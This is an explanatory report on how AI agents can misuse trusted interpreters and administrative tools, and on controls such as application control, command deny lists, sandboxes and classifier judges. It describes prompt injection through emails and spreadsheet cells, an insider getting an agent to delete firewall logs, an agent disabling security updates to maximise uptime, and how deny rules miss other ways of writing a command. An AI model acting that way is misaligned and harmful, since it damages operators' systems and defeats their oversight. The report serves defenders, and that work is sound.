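# How AI agents misuse trusted interpreters and administrative tools, and which controls limit it

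## What interpreters, administrative tools and AI agents are

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions over many steps. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and decides what it is for. Many agents can run commands on a computer using programs that are already installed and trusted there. These programs are Python, PowerShell, the shells of Linux and macOS, and the utilities administrators use to manage accounts, files and networks. The same programs that do the operator's work can also delete records, copy confidential files or open connections to a stranger's machine, and a rule that allows a program by name permits both uses. Long before agents existed, defenders saw human intruders use legitimate programs already on a system instead of malware, a technique known as living off the land.

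### Programs that take their behaviour from text

Most programs do one kind of job. A calculator, for example, adds and multiplies, and the user supplies only the numbers. An interpreter is a program that runs instructions supplied to it as text, so those instructions largely determine what it does.

A programming textbook that Source Academy publishes online defines an interpreter as a function that takes an expression of some language and performs the actions needed to evaluate it. The book stresses that this function is "just another program". For example, an interpreter has no built-in knowledge of factorials (the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to a given number), but it can compute them from a definition a line or two long. With a different definition, it does something else. Source Academy therefore describes the interpreter as a universal machine, one whose input is the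 description of another machine. The interpreter treats the user's program as a string of characters to process by fixed rules.

This matters for security because the Python program on disk has the same bytes, name, location and publisher's signature whether the text it receives makes it total a column of figures or empty a folder. Inspecting the text as well helps, but no checker can be right about every text. The same textbook sets as an exercise the classic proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever finish running on that input. The proof still allows for a checker that is right about most of the texts it meets, and a competent reader can look over ten lines of charting code and know what they do.

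The class of interpreters also has no sharp boundary. The textbook points out that almost any program counts as the interpreter of some language, and gives its own digital circuit simulator as an example. A spreadsheet application that evaluates formulas would qualify too. Anyone who lists "the interpreters" on a computer is therefore judging which programs are powerful enough to worry about.

A shell is an interpreter whose language consists mainly of requests to start other programs. In its standard for the Unix shell, The Open Group (2024) describes seven steps. The shell reads text, splits it into words and operators, and parses these into commands. It then expands the words, for instance by replacing a variable's name with its value. Finally, it sets up any redirection of input and output, runs the resulting command, and optionally waits for the command to finish and collects its exit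 status, a number that indicates success or failure. Because the shell expands words before it runs the command, the command that runs may differ from the text that someone approved.

Nearly all computers have interpreters. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, notes in *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2017) that macOS and Linux come with some version of the Unix shell, and Windows with the Command shell and PowerShell. Python runs on all three systems.

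### Tools for managing computers

An administrative tool is a legitimate utility for managing computers, accounts, files or networks. Every supported version of Windows has a large set of them built in. The index in Microsoft's *Windows Commands* has hundreds of entries, including commands that partition disks, schedule jobs, change network settings, end running processes and read event logs. Microsoft's examples of their use are routine, such as managing user accounts and making nightly backups. An administrator responsible for two thousand computers can't practically repeat each task by hand on every one, so she writes a file of commands, called a script, and an interpreter runs it on each machine.

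Such tools are powerful because the work requires it. Whoever manages accounts must be able to remove one, and the Windows utility that makes backups can also delete the catalogue of earlier ones. Four security agencies from the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised against removing PowerShell, which is both an interpreter and an administrative tool. NSA's *Keeping PowerShell* (2022) acknowledges that in many publicly known intrusions, including ransomware attacks, the intruders used PowerShell once they were inside. But defenders also need it for forensics, incident response and automating routine work, and blocking it stops parts of Windows from running properly. The agencies recommend configuring and monitoring PowerShell rather than removing it. The same reasoning applies to most of the programs discussed here, because removing them would make a computer safer in one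 respect but leave nobody able to run it.

### How an agent runs a command

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. Anthropic describes Claude as the model and Claude Code, its coding agent, as the harness, which lets the model access files and run shell commands, and provides the permission checks and the loop that chains actions together.

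Suppose an analyst has a spreadsheet of the year's sales and asks an agent for a bar chart by month. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. The harness puts her request together with other material, such as its standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends the whole to the model.
2. The model answers with text. Part of it is a request to use a tool, in this case to run a short Python program that opens the spreadsheet, adds up the sales for each month and saves a picture.
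3. The harness checks the request. Depending on its settings it may go ahead, refuse, or ask the analyst. Some harnesses consult an allowlist and a denylist here, a list of what may run without further question and a list of what may never run.
4. The harness hands the command to a shell, and the shell starts Python as a new process (a running instance of a program) under the analyst's user account.
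5. Python works through the text. Each time it opens or writes a file, the operating system checks whether the analyst's account has permission, and it has.
6. Whatever Python prints, error messages included, goes back to the harness. The harness adds it to the conversation and calls the model again.

If the program looks for a "Sales" column but the column is headed "Revenue", step 6 returns an error, and the model proposes a corrected program. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness appends each tool call and its output to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished (InfoQ, 2026). Drawing a chart might take three or four rounds. Larger jobs take far more, and according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the agent could make hundreds of tool calls before replying to its user.

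The path contains two checks. At step 3, the harness can check only the text of the command, because the command has not run yet. At step 5, the operating system handles real files, but it checks only the account and its permissions. As described so far, neither check considers whether or why the analyst wanted the command run.

A harness could limit the model to a single tool that draws charts, so that the model's output could do no harm beyond a bad chart. Designers of coding agents have mostly chosen general-purpose tools instead, which make the agent more useful but also increase its exposure to misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Code* describes a product that works in the developer's existing environment with the developer's own tools, though it asks for explicit permission before it changes files or runs commands. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it can help with anything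 a person can do from the command line. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, see the same choice in several research systems, whose harnesses reuse the host computer's general-purpose programs instead of a small, closed set of new instructions.

### Three ways of leaving the intended purpose

The operator's intended purpose is the work they deployed the agent to do, within the limits they would take for granted. Operators leave much of this unwritten. An analyst who asks for a chart doesn't add that the agent should leave her email alone. The ability to pursue underspecified objectives is part of what distinguishes agents from earlier systems, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and other government cyber security agencies, six in all, in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand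 and the United Kingdom. An agent can depart from its intended purpose in three ways, and the guidance gives an example of each.

A person with access to an agent may direct it to do something other than its intended task. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives an agent that installs software patches broad permission to write to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow it to delete the logs no matter who asks.

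The redirection may also come from text written by someone without access. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email whose instructions lead an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware. The weakness lies in steps 1 and 6 of the path above. The analyst's request, the contents of her spreadsheet and the output of every tool reach the model as text in one prompt, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are information. A program is also data to an interpreter such as Python, but Python runs only the text that someone gives it as a program. A model may act on text it was given to read, such as a sentence in a spreadsheet cell written by whoever supplied the figures.

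The third way requires no adversary, because the agent itself pursues its assigned goal by means its operator did not intend. The guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a server's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. Researchers use the term specification gaming when an agent meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. An agent that misunderstands an ambiguous request can cause the same result.

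The same tool call can occur in all three cases. An agent might delete a folder of old logs because an insider who wanted to hide something asked it to, because a planted sentence in a support ticket called for it, or because the operator asked it to free some disk space and the logs were the largest thing on the disk. The program, the account and the text of the command can be identical in each case, and identical to those of a legitimate clean-up that the operator wanted. The cases differ in where the instruction came from and what the operator would have accepted, but the call contains neither. To tell them apart, a defender needs information from outside the call. The alternative is to limit what any call can do, whatever the reason for it.

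### Inherited authority

The damage a misdirected command can do depends on its authority, meaning everything a process can read, change or contact under the account and limits it runs with. In the chart example, Python runs under the analyst's account, so by default it has her authority. The task only requires reading one spreadsheet and writing one picture, but her account can probably also open her correspondence, her department's shared drives and any passwords she has saved in files, and can connect to the internet. If she is an administrator, that authority may extend to other machines, since PowerShell can run commands remotely and by default accepts accounts with administrative rights on the destination machine.

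Security engineers call this kind of authority ambient. A program only has to name the file it wants, and the operating system grants or refuses the request according to who is running the program. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out a contrasting principle, that programs should have no access by default and should get only the privileges their jobs require. Hegelich and colleagues argue that coding agents routinely reverse this default. Once installed, the agents inherit access to the user's files, credentials and network connections, and then they read text from strangers.

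People also work with more authority than they need every day, and the analyst could have emptied the shared drive herself at any time. The drive is safe mostly because she doesn't want to empty it. An agent acting for her could empty it even if she didn't want that.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the standard account of how a program comes to misuse its authority. It tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who used Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned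 the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy then has trouble identifying the mistake. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its home directory, but some user might have a legitimate reason to want it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until the staff added the licence in another part of the system. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, until Hardy's last written version had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

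Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It was supposed to write statistics with its own authority and debugging output with the customer's, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to which file. He therefore called it a confused deputy, meaning a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first tried a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing records because he wouldn't have one. Hardy had an interest in recommending capabilities, as senior architect at Key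 Logic, which made an operating system built on them, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on that remedy.

Hegelich and colleagues apply the diagnosis to agents. One master is the human who installed the agent, and the other is whatever web page, file or tool description the agent last retrieved. ASD's ACSC also uses the term "confused deputy" when a user with few privileges gets an agent with many to do what he could not do himself. The term fits prompt injection and the insider with the firewall logs well. It fits less closely in one respect, because Hardy's customer supplied only a file name, whereas an injected text can supply the whole plan. Some departures from purpose involve no confused deputy, because the agent has only one master. Examples are the agent that turns off security updates and an agent whose own user, with every permission the job needs, sets it to work against his employer.

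Something like Hardy's remedy would still help in those cases, because it limits what the process can do, whatever text prompted the command. If the Python process in the chart example could only read one spreadsheet and write one picture, it could not reach the analyst's email. Someone can list those files in advance for a chart, but this is much harder when the request is to find out why a server has become slow, since part of the job is discovering which files matter.

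## Application control on Windows and the experience of living off the land

Many organisations already limit what runs on their computers, but they do it program by program, using operating-system rules known as application control. Application control usually blocks everything that isn't on an allowlist, whereas antivirus software blocks only what it recognises as bad. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the American standards institute NIST, explains the technique under its older name.

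Before a program starts, the system checks its file against the rules. How the system recognises the file determines how far an approval can be trusted.

### How a rule recognises a program

The loosest useful rule is a path rule, which allows every program in a given folder to run. Sedgewick and colleagues consider a path very weak by itself, because any malicious file placed in the folder will also run. The rule is stronger when only authorised administrators can add or change files there. Path rules also survive updates, since a patched program normally stays in the same folder. A file's name is too general to use alone, because an infected file keeps its name. File size adds little, since a malicious file can be the same size as a harmless one.

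A cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, is much more exact. In practice, any change to the contents produces a different hash. A hash rule matches a file wherever it is and whatever its name. However, someone must first establish that the hash belongs to a good file, and every update to the file changes the hash. Patched software may stop working until administrators add the new hash, and versions with known vulnerabilities can still run until they remove the old ones.

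The remaining attribute is the publisher's digital signature. According to Microsoft, a signature verifies the developer's identity and shows that nobody else has tampered with the app since publication. An administrator can approve a single signed file or everything from one publisher. Approving a publisher saves a great deal of work, because the administrator has to update the rule only when a new publisher appears or an existing one changes its signing key. However, it gives all of the publisher's products the same trust. PowerShell and Windows' built-in administrative tools come from Microsoft, so a rule that approves Microsoft as a publisher allows them along with the rest of the operating system. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend combining signatures with hashes for accuracy, but warn that the upkeep can be a significant burden.

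Newer systems can also decide whether to allow a program based on how it was installed. Intune, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's devices, can tag the applications it installs, and the application control policy then approves them automatically. Microsoft says the tag identifies an app as installed by a known source.

These attributes all concern where a file came from or whether it has changed, not the text an interpreter will receive once it is running.

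Many products can check scripts as well as programs, but Sedgewick and colleagues found that only some could approve individual script files. Others could only permit or block a whole class of scripts, and generally blocked them by blocking the interpreter. Approving individual scripts works well for a nightly backup, where the same file runs for years and somebody can read it first. But an AI agent writes new programs as it works, often one for each request, so nobody can approve them in advance by hash or signature.

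### What approving a program permits

Windows has two application control systems, AppLocker and the newer App Control for Business. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* states that AppLocker can allow an application to start or block it, but doesn't control its behaviour afterwards. It also states that administrators should keep using access control lists, the permissions attached to files, because AppLocker's path rules don't replace them.

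An administrator who approves a program approves everything it can do with its account's permissions. Many programs can do little harm. For example, a tool that only converts images could damage some image files. Python, however, can open any file and connect to any host that the account is allowed to access, so approving it means approving nearly everything the account can do.

Someone using an account can produce any effect that its permissions allow and that at least one allowed program can bring about. Blocking a program therefore reduces what the user can do only if that program could produce an effect that none of the remaining programs can. If one remaining program can produce every effect the permissions allow, blocking any number of others leaves the user able to do just as much.

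A hypothetical company runs a reporting agent under a dedicated account. The account can read five folders, write to two and contact four hosts, for a total of 11 permissions. The weekly report needs three of them: reading the sales folder, writing to the reports folder and contacting the mail server. The other eight are left over from earlier projects, and one of them lets the agent read the payroll folder.

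Worried about misuse, the administrator blocks PowerShell, a file-copying utility and a file-transfer program by name. She can't block Python, because the agent uses it to produce the report. Python can still read all five folders, write to both and contact all four hosts, so her three rules have removed none of the eight surplus permissions. If she instead removes those permissions from the account, Python and every other program running under that account lose them.

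| | Account at the start | After blocking other programs, with Python allowed | After narrowing the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folders it can read | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Folders it can write to | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hosts it can contact | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total permissions | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Surplus to the task | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The count is crude because access to payroll probably matters more than the other seven combined. Narrowing the account also leaves three permissions that a misdirected agent could abuse, for example by writing false figures into the report or mailing the sales data to the wrong person.

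Blocking programs by name is sometimes useful. Some programs run with more authority than the person who starts them, as Hardy's compiler did at Tymshare. Blocking such a program prevents effects that Python could not produce under the ordinary account. Blocking also works when the list of allowed programs includes no general interpreter. Sedgewick and colleagues give the example of a public kiosk where users can run only a web browser. The argument against blocking by name applies to computers where a general interpreter has to stay, as it nearly always does where an agent runs commands.

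### How intruders came to use trusted programs

Human intruders have exploited this gap for years, and security researchers were calling the practice "living off the land" by 2013. On Windows it relies mainly on programs that come with the system, carry Microsoft's signature and have what *ProblemChild* (2020) calls "alternative or unexpected features outside of their core functionality". For example, administrators use the Windows task scheduling utility to run jobs at night, but an intruder can misuse it to gain higher privileges.

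An intruder who uses tools already on the machine brings in fewer files of his own, so antivirus software has less to recognise, and his actions resemble ordinary administration. Hutchins (2025) points out in *Living Off the LLM* that defenders have typically already put tools such as PowerShell on their allowlists. An allowlist built around trusted publishers approves in advance the tools that such an intruder uses.

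Volunteers and researchers have collected such programs in public catalogues. The best known for Windows is LOLBAS, short for Living Off The Land Binaries, Scripts and Libraries. GTFOBins covers Unix systems and LOOBins covers macOS. Defenders use these catalogues to decide which programs to watch or block, though attackers can read them too.

The largest count of living off the land comes from Barr-Smith and colleagues, who surveyed a broad range of Windows malware in 2021. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that they analysed nearly 32 million samples and found that 9.6% used programs native to the system. The study counted malicious files rather than attacks, so the figure excludes intrusions that involve no malicious file. It also doesn't measure how often intruders use these tools by hand once they are inside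 a network, which is closer to what a misdirected agent would do.

### What government agencies found in 2024

The best public account of intrusions into working networks is *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* (CISA, 2024), a guide that ten government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand issued in February 2024. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners drew on their own incident investigations and on red-team exercises, in which their staff attacked organisations to test their defences. Some of the cases involved Volt Typhoon, a group that the guide links to the Chinese state and that had compromised critical infrastructure.

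CISA and its partner agencies call it a common misconception that legitimate administrative tools are safe to allow everywhere. The files have trusted hashes and signatures because administrators use them legitimately, which can mislead defenders into thinking the tools are safe for all users. The agencies advise restricting each tool to the people who need it rather than banning it, and they also recommend logging attempts to use it and raising alerts on unusual use.

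CISA's red teams often found such programs open to every user, including people with no administrative duties. They also found overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft tool that runs commands on other computers across a network. The exceptions existed because administrators use PsExec regularly, but they also let an intruder use it to move from machine to machine. The red teams frequently used publicly known techniques, which defenders rarely detected. Some exercises showed how an attacker could take over an organisation's entire Windows domain, the system that manages its accounts and computers, while spending little or nothing on tools.

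In their published findings, the agencies say only "often" and "rarely", and give neither the number of exercises nor a detection rate. The red teams tested American federal networks and others whose owners had asked for a test, so the results can't be generalised to all organisations. They do show that the weakness was common enough for experienced testers to keep finding it.

Several causes lay in how organisations ran their security. Many had no baseline, a record of normal activity that would help analysts recognise abnormal activity. Security and IT staff worked separately, so the people reading the logs didn't know what administrators normally did. Default settings recorded too little. Some detection products produced more alerts than anyone could work through, partly because backup accounts and vulnerability scanners routinely perform powerful actions that look suspicious. Other products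 produced too few alerts, because the vendor assumed that built-in tools were safe or the customer had asked for those tools to be ignored.

The agencies first advise organisations to log activity in detail and send the logs to a central store, separate from the computers being logged, where an intruder can't alter or erase them. Organisations should then build baselines of normal activity for accounts, tools and network traffic, and automatically compare new activity with them. For instance, an ordinary office worker almost never opens a command prompt, so it is worth investigating when one does. The guide also suggests choosing a small set of administrative tools, logging their use thoroughly, and blocking or raising an alert on all others.

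One of the guide's worked examples concerns a Windows utility that can copy the database of an organisation's accounts, including hashed passwords. An administrator might need such a copy, but state-sponsored intruders have made them too, and an analyst can't tell which happened from the command alone. The guide advises checking who ran it, whether that account normally does such work, what files appeared, and whether a remote connection or a large transfer took place at about the same time. This is behavioural detection, which judges sequences of actions instead of recognising known malicious files. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) treats it as a necessity, because a file scanner has nothing to match when a tool has both legitimate and malicious uses.

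Baselines suit some agents better than others. The agencies say that automated tools should be predictable in when they run, which computers they connect from and to, and which accounts they affect. The hypothetical reporting agent could meet that standard, since it has its own account and does the same job every week. An agent that works under an analyst's account and takes whatever request comes next would be much harder to profile. A coding agent that starts interpreters all day may also set off alerts meant for intruders.

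The guide also recommends allowlisting, partly because it makes detection easier. If each business role can run only a limited set of programs, activity passes through what the agencies call "a narrow path that is easier to monitor". But they say that no foolproof solution exists. Even organisations that follow the advice have trouble telling an intruder from an administrator.

### Microsoft's remedies and what they cost

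Microsoft offers three remedies for trusted programs that attackers can misuse. The first is to block the ones an organisation doesn't need. Microsoft publishes a list of programs that an attacker could use to get around application control, many of them Microsoft's own. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) urged administrators to test the rules and apply them to programs they weren't using. BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) reports that Microsoft compiled the May 2022 version of the list with members of the security community and recommended blocking each program unless the organisation specifically required it.

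*Application Control for Business, Schema Definition* (paulberg, 2025), a post by a Microsoft employee on the company's blog, also recommends blocking interpreters, including PowerShell, the build tool MSBuild and a Windows script host, unless they are absolutely necessary for the business. This is somewhat at odds with the advice from NSA and its partners to keep PowerShell, although the exception for necessary programs resolves much of the conflict.

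To use the block list, an administrator has to find out what every department runs, including old scripts used only once a quarter, then test the rules and keep them current. Mistakes can be awkward to correct because in AppLocker a deny rule overrides any allow rule. An administrator who denies PowerShell to everybody can't restore it to the server team by adding an allow rule. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker allow and deny actions on rules* advises against relying on a denylist as the main strategy, since it doesn't scale well for most organisations. The block list works best as an addition to an allowlist. Australia's Essential Eight, a government set of baseline security measures, uses it that way, and Microsoft's guide to those measures calls for the list at the upper two of three maturity levels.

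The second remedy keeps PowerShell but restricts its language. PowerShell has several language modes, and according to Microsoft the default is full language, which permits everything. In constrained language mode, a script can still run ordinary commands, loops and conditions, but it loses most of the features for calling arbitrary functions inside Windows. Microsoft (2017) explained that this mode is meant to work with system-wide application control. When PowerShell detects that a system-wide application control policy is in force, it switches to constrained mode automatically, but scripts that the policy trusts can still use the full language.

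PowerShell's execution policy is a separate and much weaker setting than constrained mode. Microsoft's *Review Windows PowerShell and AppLocker* calls the execution policy a safety net for inexperienced users, because it can check only whether a script was downloaded and whether it is signed.

Constrained mode breaks in-house scripts that depend on the full language, so an administrator must find them and either rewrite them or have the policy trust them. If a fully trusted script tries to load an untrusted one into its own session, PowerShell stops with an error, since the untrusted code would otherwise gain the trusted script's powers. Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode and the Dot-Source Operator* explains this problem for people who have split their scripts across several files. PowerShell's behaviour under App Control also differs between versions of Windows and PowerShell,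 as Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* notes, so a script that works on one machine may fail on another.

PowerShell's constrained mode helps against intruders, who often want the deep access to Windows that it removes. It does less against an agent that has strayed from its purpose, because the ordinary commands for copying, moving and deleting files still work. It limits how the reporting agent can write scripts, but the agent's account keeps all 11 permissions. The mode also applies only to PowerShell, so it does not restrict Python on the same computer.

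The third remedy is to scan scripts just before they run, through the Windows Antimalware Scan Interface. PowerShell and several other script hosts use it to pass a script's text to the installed antivirus product, which can then stop the script. Because the check comes so late, the scanner can often see instructions that were disguised or encoded in the original file. Of the three remedies, only this one examines the instructions given to the interpreter.

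This scanning works only with interpreters whose developers have built in the request for a scan. Similarly, AppLocker can control a script only if the program that runs it requests a decision from AppLocker and enforces it. AppLocker therefore covers PowerShell scripts, Windows batch files and two older Windows scripting languages, but not Perl scripts or Office macros. Microsoft tells administrators to secure the programs that run those through the programs' own settings.

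A scanner also has to judge whether a script is harmful from its text. It can recognise code that resembles known attacks, but it sometimes flags legitimate scripts that are unusual, and an administrator then has to investigate and perhaps write an exception. The text does not show whether the operator wanted the script to run.

All three remedies depend on an application control policy or work best alongside one, and the policy takes effort to set up and maintain. Microsoft now directs customers to App Control for Business because AppLocker receives only security fixes. Administrators normally start in audit mode, which logs what the rules would have blocked without blocking it, and switch to enforcement once the log stops showing unexpected blocks. NIST advises organizations to expect to need dedicated staff, much as they would for antivirus software. Even stable rules occasionally need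 attention. Microsoft's *Windows support for the Application Control for Business new CA handling logic* (2025) describes a 2025 change in how Windows interprets certain rules that identify programs by the certificate authorities behind Microsoft's own signatures.

Organisations can reduce the work by accepting broader rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows Defender application control*, a published design for government computers, combines publisher and path rules, automatically approves whatever a managed installer delivers, and applies Microsoft's block list. Such a policy is far easier to maintain than a list of hashes, but each broad rule approves programs that nobody has examined individually.

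### Programs nobody has approved

Application control is still very good at its intended job of keeping unknown programs from running. Antivirus software has to recognise a malicious file, and attackers can make a new one for each victim. An allowlist blocks the new file because nobody has approved it. Sedgewick and colleagues judge the technique significantly more effective than conventional antivirus software against unknown malware when administrators configure it properly.

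Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender Application Control* reports that 96% of the malware in an analysis of data from the company's own security product was unsigned. A policy that admitted only signed programs would have stopped nearly all of those files from running. The figure is several years old and comes from a company promoting the control. It also dates from a time when most targets didn't require signatures, and some attackers would have obtained them if they had needed to. Still, Barr-Smith and colleagues' result also suggests a large benefit, since about nine in ten of their samples were not found to use the system's own programs.

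This protection also applies to agents. Suppose a planted sentence in a web page leads the reporting agent to download and start a remote-control program. If an allowlist is enforced, Windows blocks the program and logs the attempt, which somebody may notice. The attacker then has to use Python and whatever else the agent can already run, which takes more effort and limits him to the account's permissions.

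Coding agents are a harder case because their job is to produce new programs. Each time an agent changes and recompiles a program, the new version has a new hash and usually no signature, so a strict allowlist will stop the agent's work. If an administrator exempts the agent's build folder, she creates a path rule for a folder the agent can write to, which is the weak arrangement NIST warns about. She can limit what the resulting processes can reach, for example with a sandbox or an account with fewer permissions, without having to approve each new program.

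## Command lists in coding agents

Coding agents have a form of application control that works on commands instead of program files. Before the harness passes a command to the shell, it compares the command's text with rules written by the developer or her organisation. The rules sort commands into three lists: deny, allow, and ask a person or a second model. They still identify trusted programs by name, but a rule can cover only part of what a program does. For example, a developer can allow Git, which keeps a software project's history, to record changes on her computer but not to send them to a shared server.

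*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes these three lists as the common practice among agents that work in a terminal. In the paper's model, nobody has to write the ask list, because it contains every command that the other two lists don't cover.

### Deny, ask and allow

Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. In Anthropic's example, one rule denies every command for Amazon's cloud service. Adding a narrower rule that allows the agent to list the files stored there has no effect, because the deny rule matches first.

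Codex has the same three outcomes, which it calls forbidden, prompt and allow. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the feature as experimental and states that the strictest decision applies when several rules match. In practice, this gives the same result as Claude Code's order. The examples below come from the two companies' documentation and OpenAI's account of its internal settings.

| Outcome | Claude Code | Codex |
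|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Any command for Amazon's cloud service | An older text-search program, with a note recommending a newer one |
| Ask first | Sending recorded changes to a shared server | Viewing a pull request, a proposed change that awaits review |
| Run without asking | Running the project's tests | Listing what is running on a group of servers |

Operators can reasonably put the same command on different lists. OpenAI's documentation gives viewing a pull request as its example of a command that needs approval, but OpenAI lets its own engineers' agents view pull requests without approval (OpenAI, 2026).

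Other agents check their rules in a different order. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, then allow, then ask. Suppose a developer allows all Git commands but adds an ask rule for sending changes to the shared server. Claude Code would ask her before sending them, but Docker's agent would send them without asking because it reaches the broad allow rule first. Anyone who copies a list from one agent to another should check whether the two use the same order.

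If no rule matches a command, Claude Code's Manual mode asks the developer for approval, unless the command is in a built-in read-only set, which includes commands that list a folder. The developer can approve the command once or choose not to be asked again, in which case Claude Code usually saves a new allow rule for that project. Codex's rules apply to commands that the agent tries to run outside its sandbox, where the operating system limits what commands can reach.

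The harness enforces all these rules, and the model's decisions can't change them. A developer may write in the project's instructions that the agent should never send changes to the server. That influences what the model tries to do, but Anthropic says it doesn't change what the harness permits. An organisation can centrally set deny rules that its developers' own settings can't override.

### Written form and effect

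A rule matches the text of a command, but the developer who wrote the rule cares about the command's effect. For example, a developer might deny the command that sends changes to the server because she doesn't want unfinished work to reach her colleagues. She would object just as much to any other command that sent the work.

Chen and Lin express the difference formally. A deny rule *r* is a yes-or-no test on a command *c* and its list of arguments *a*, the words that follow the command's name:

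*r*(*c*, *a*) = yes or no

A denylist blocks the command if the result is yes for at least one of its rules.

An effect is a change in the system's state. Let *S* be the set of all states that some part of the computer can be in, such as every possible arrangement of files on its disk. Chen and Lin define an operation as a function from states to states:

*o*: *S* → *S*

A command performs the operation if the computer is in state *s* before the command runs and in state *o*(*s*) afterwards.

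Many combinations of command and arguments can produce the same change. For example, a text editor, a file manager or a one-line Python program can each create an empty file called "notes" in a folder. To block a change fully, a list has to match every available command that can produce it. The administrator in the earlier example had this problem when she blocked three programs but not Python.

The same command can also have different effects depending on the state it starts from. For example, `git push` may send changes to a private repository in one project and a public one in another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that this can be the difference between routine work and a leak.

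Chen and Lin examined 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects. Among lists that aimed to block a given kind of file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% did not block it fully, depending on the operation. This standard is strict, since a list fails if it misses one command. Chen and Lin also had to infer each list's aim from what it blocked, and some developers may have wanted to catch only the usual form of a command. About 95% of the lists came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity, so the results may not apply to lists that a security team maintains.

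Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that a deny rule covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command and ["isn't a security boundary around the program"](S1).

Anthropic also says that rules that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. File rules cover only Claude's own file tools and the file commands that the harness recognises, so Anthropic directs anyone who needs to cover every process to the sandbox. The University of Vermont tells its staff that Claude Code checks permission rules itself before a tool runs, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox whatever the command does.

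A shell accepts several commands on one line, so a dangerous command could be attached to an allowed one. Claude Code splits such a line and runs it without asking the user only if every part qualifies. If any part matches a deny rule, it refuses the whole line. Codex splits simple chains in the same way, but it treats more elaborate scripts as a single command, so a rule that allows one part can't approve the rest.

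A missed match matters more in a denylist than in an allowlist. An allow rule that fails to match a harmless command causes an unnecessary approval prompt. But if a deny rule fails to match a harmful command, the remaining rules apply, and often the only safeguard left is the person answering the prompt.

### Approval fatigue

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who are asked to approve many actions in a row stop paying close attention to them.

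The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove inattention, because most of an agent's commands are routine and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. In Anthropic's later figures, users reject 3% of individual permission requests and 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. That gap doesn't prove inattention either, since people may reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one.

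Anthropic also commissioned a more direct test. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent in a prepared environment, without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

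The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. That could partly explain the low refusal rate, but it doesn't readily explain why the rate fell as the requests accumulated.

Developers also avoid permission prompts by writing broader rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code on the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5% and rules for interpreters such as Python at another 43%, and considers the two "essentially equivalent in practice". A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

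### A second model as judge

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic now makes auto mode the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, although users and organisations can choose another mode.

Anthropic's harness still checks deny rules and explicit ask rules before it calls the judge. Actions that match an allow rule generally go ahead, as do read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. The judge reviews nearly everything else.

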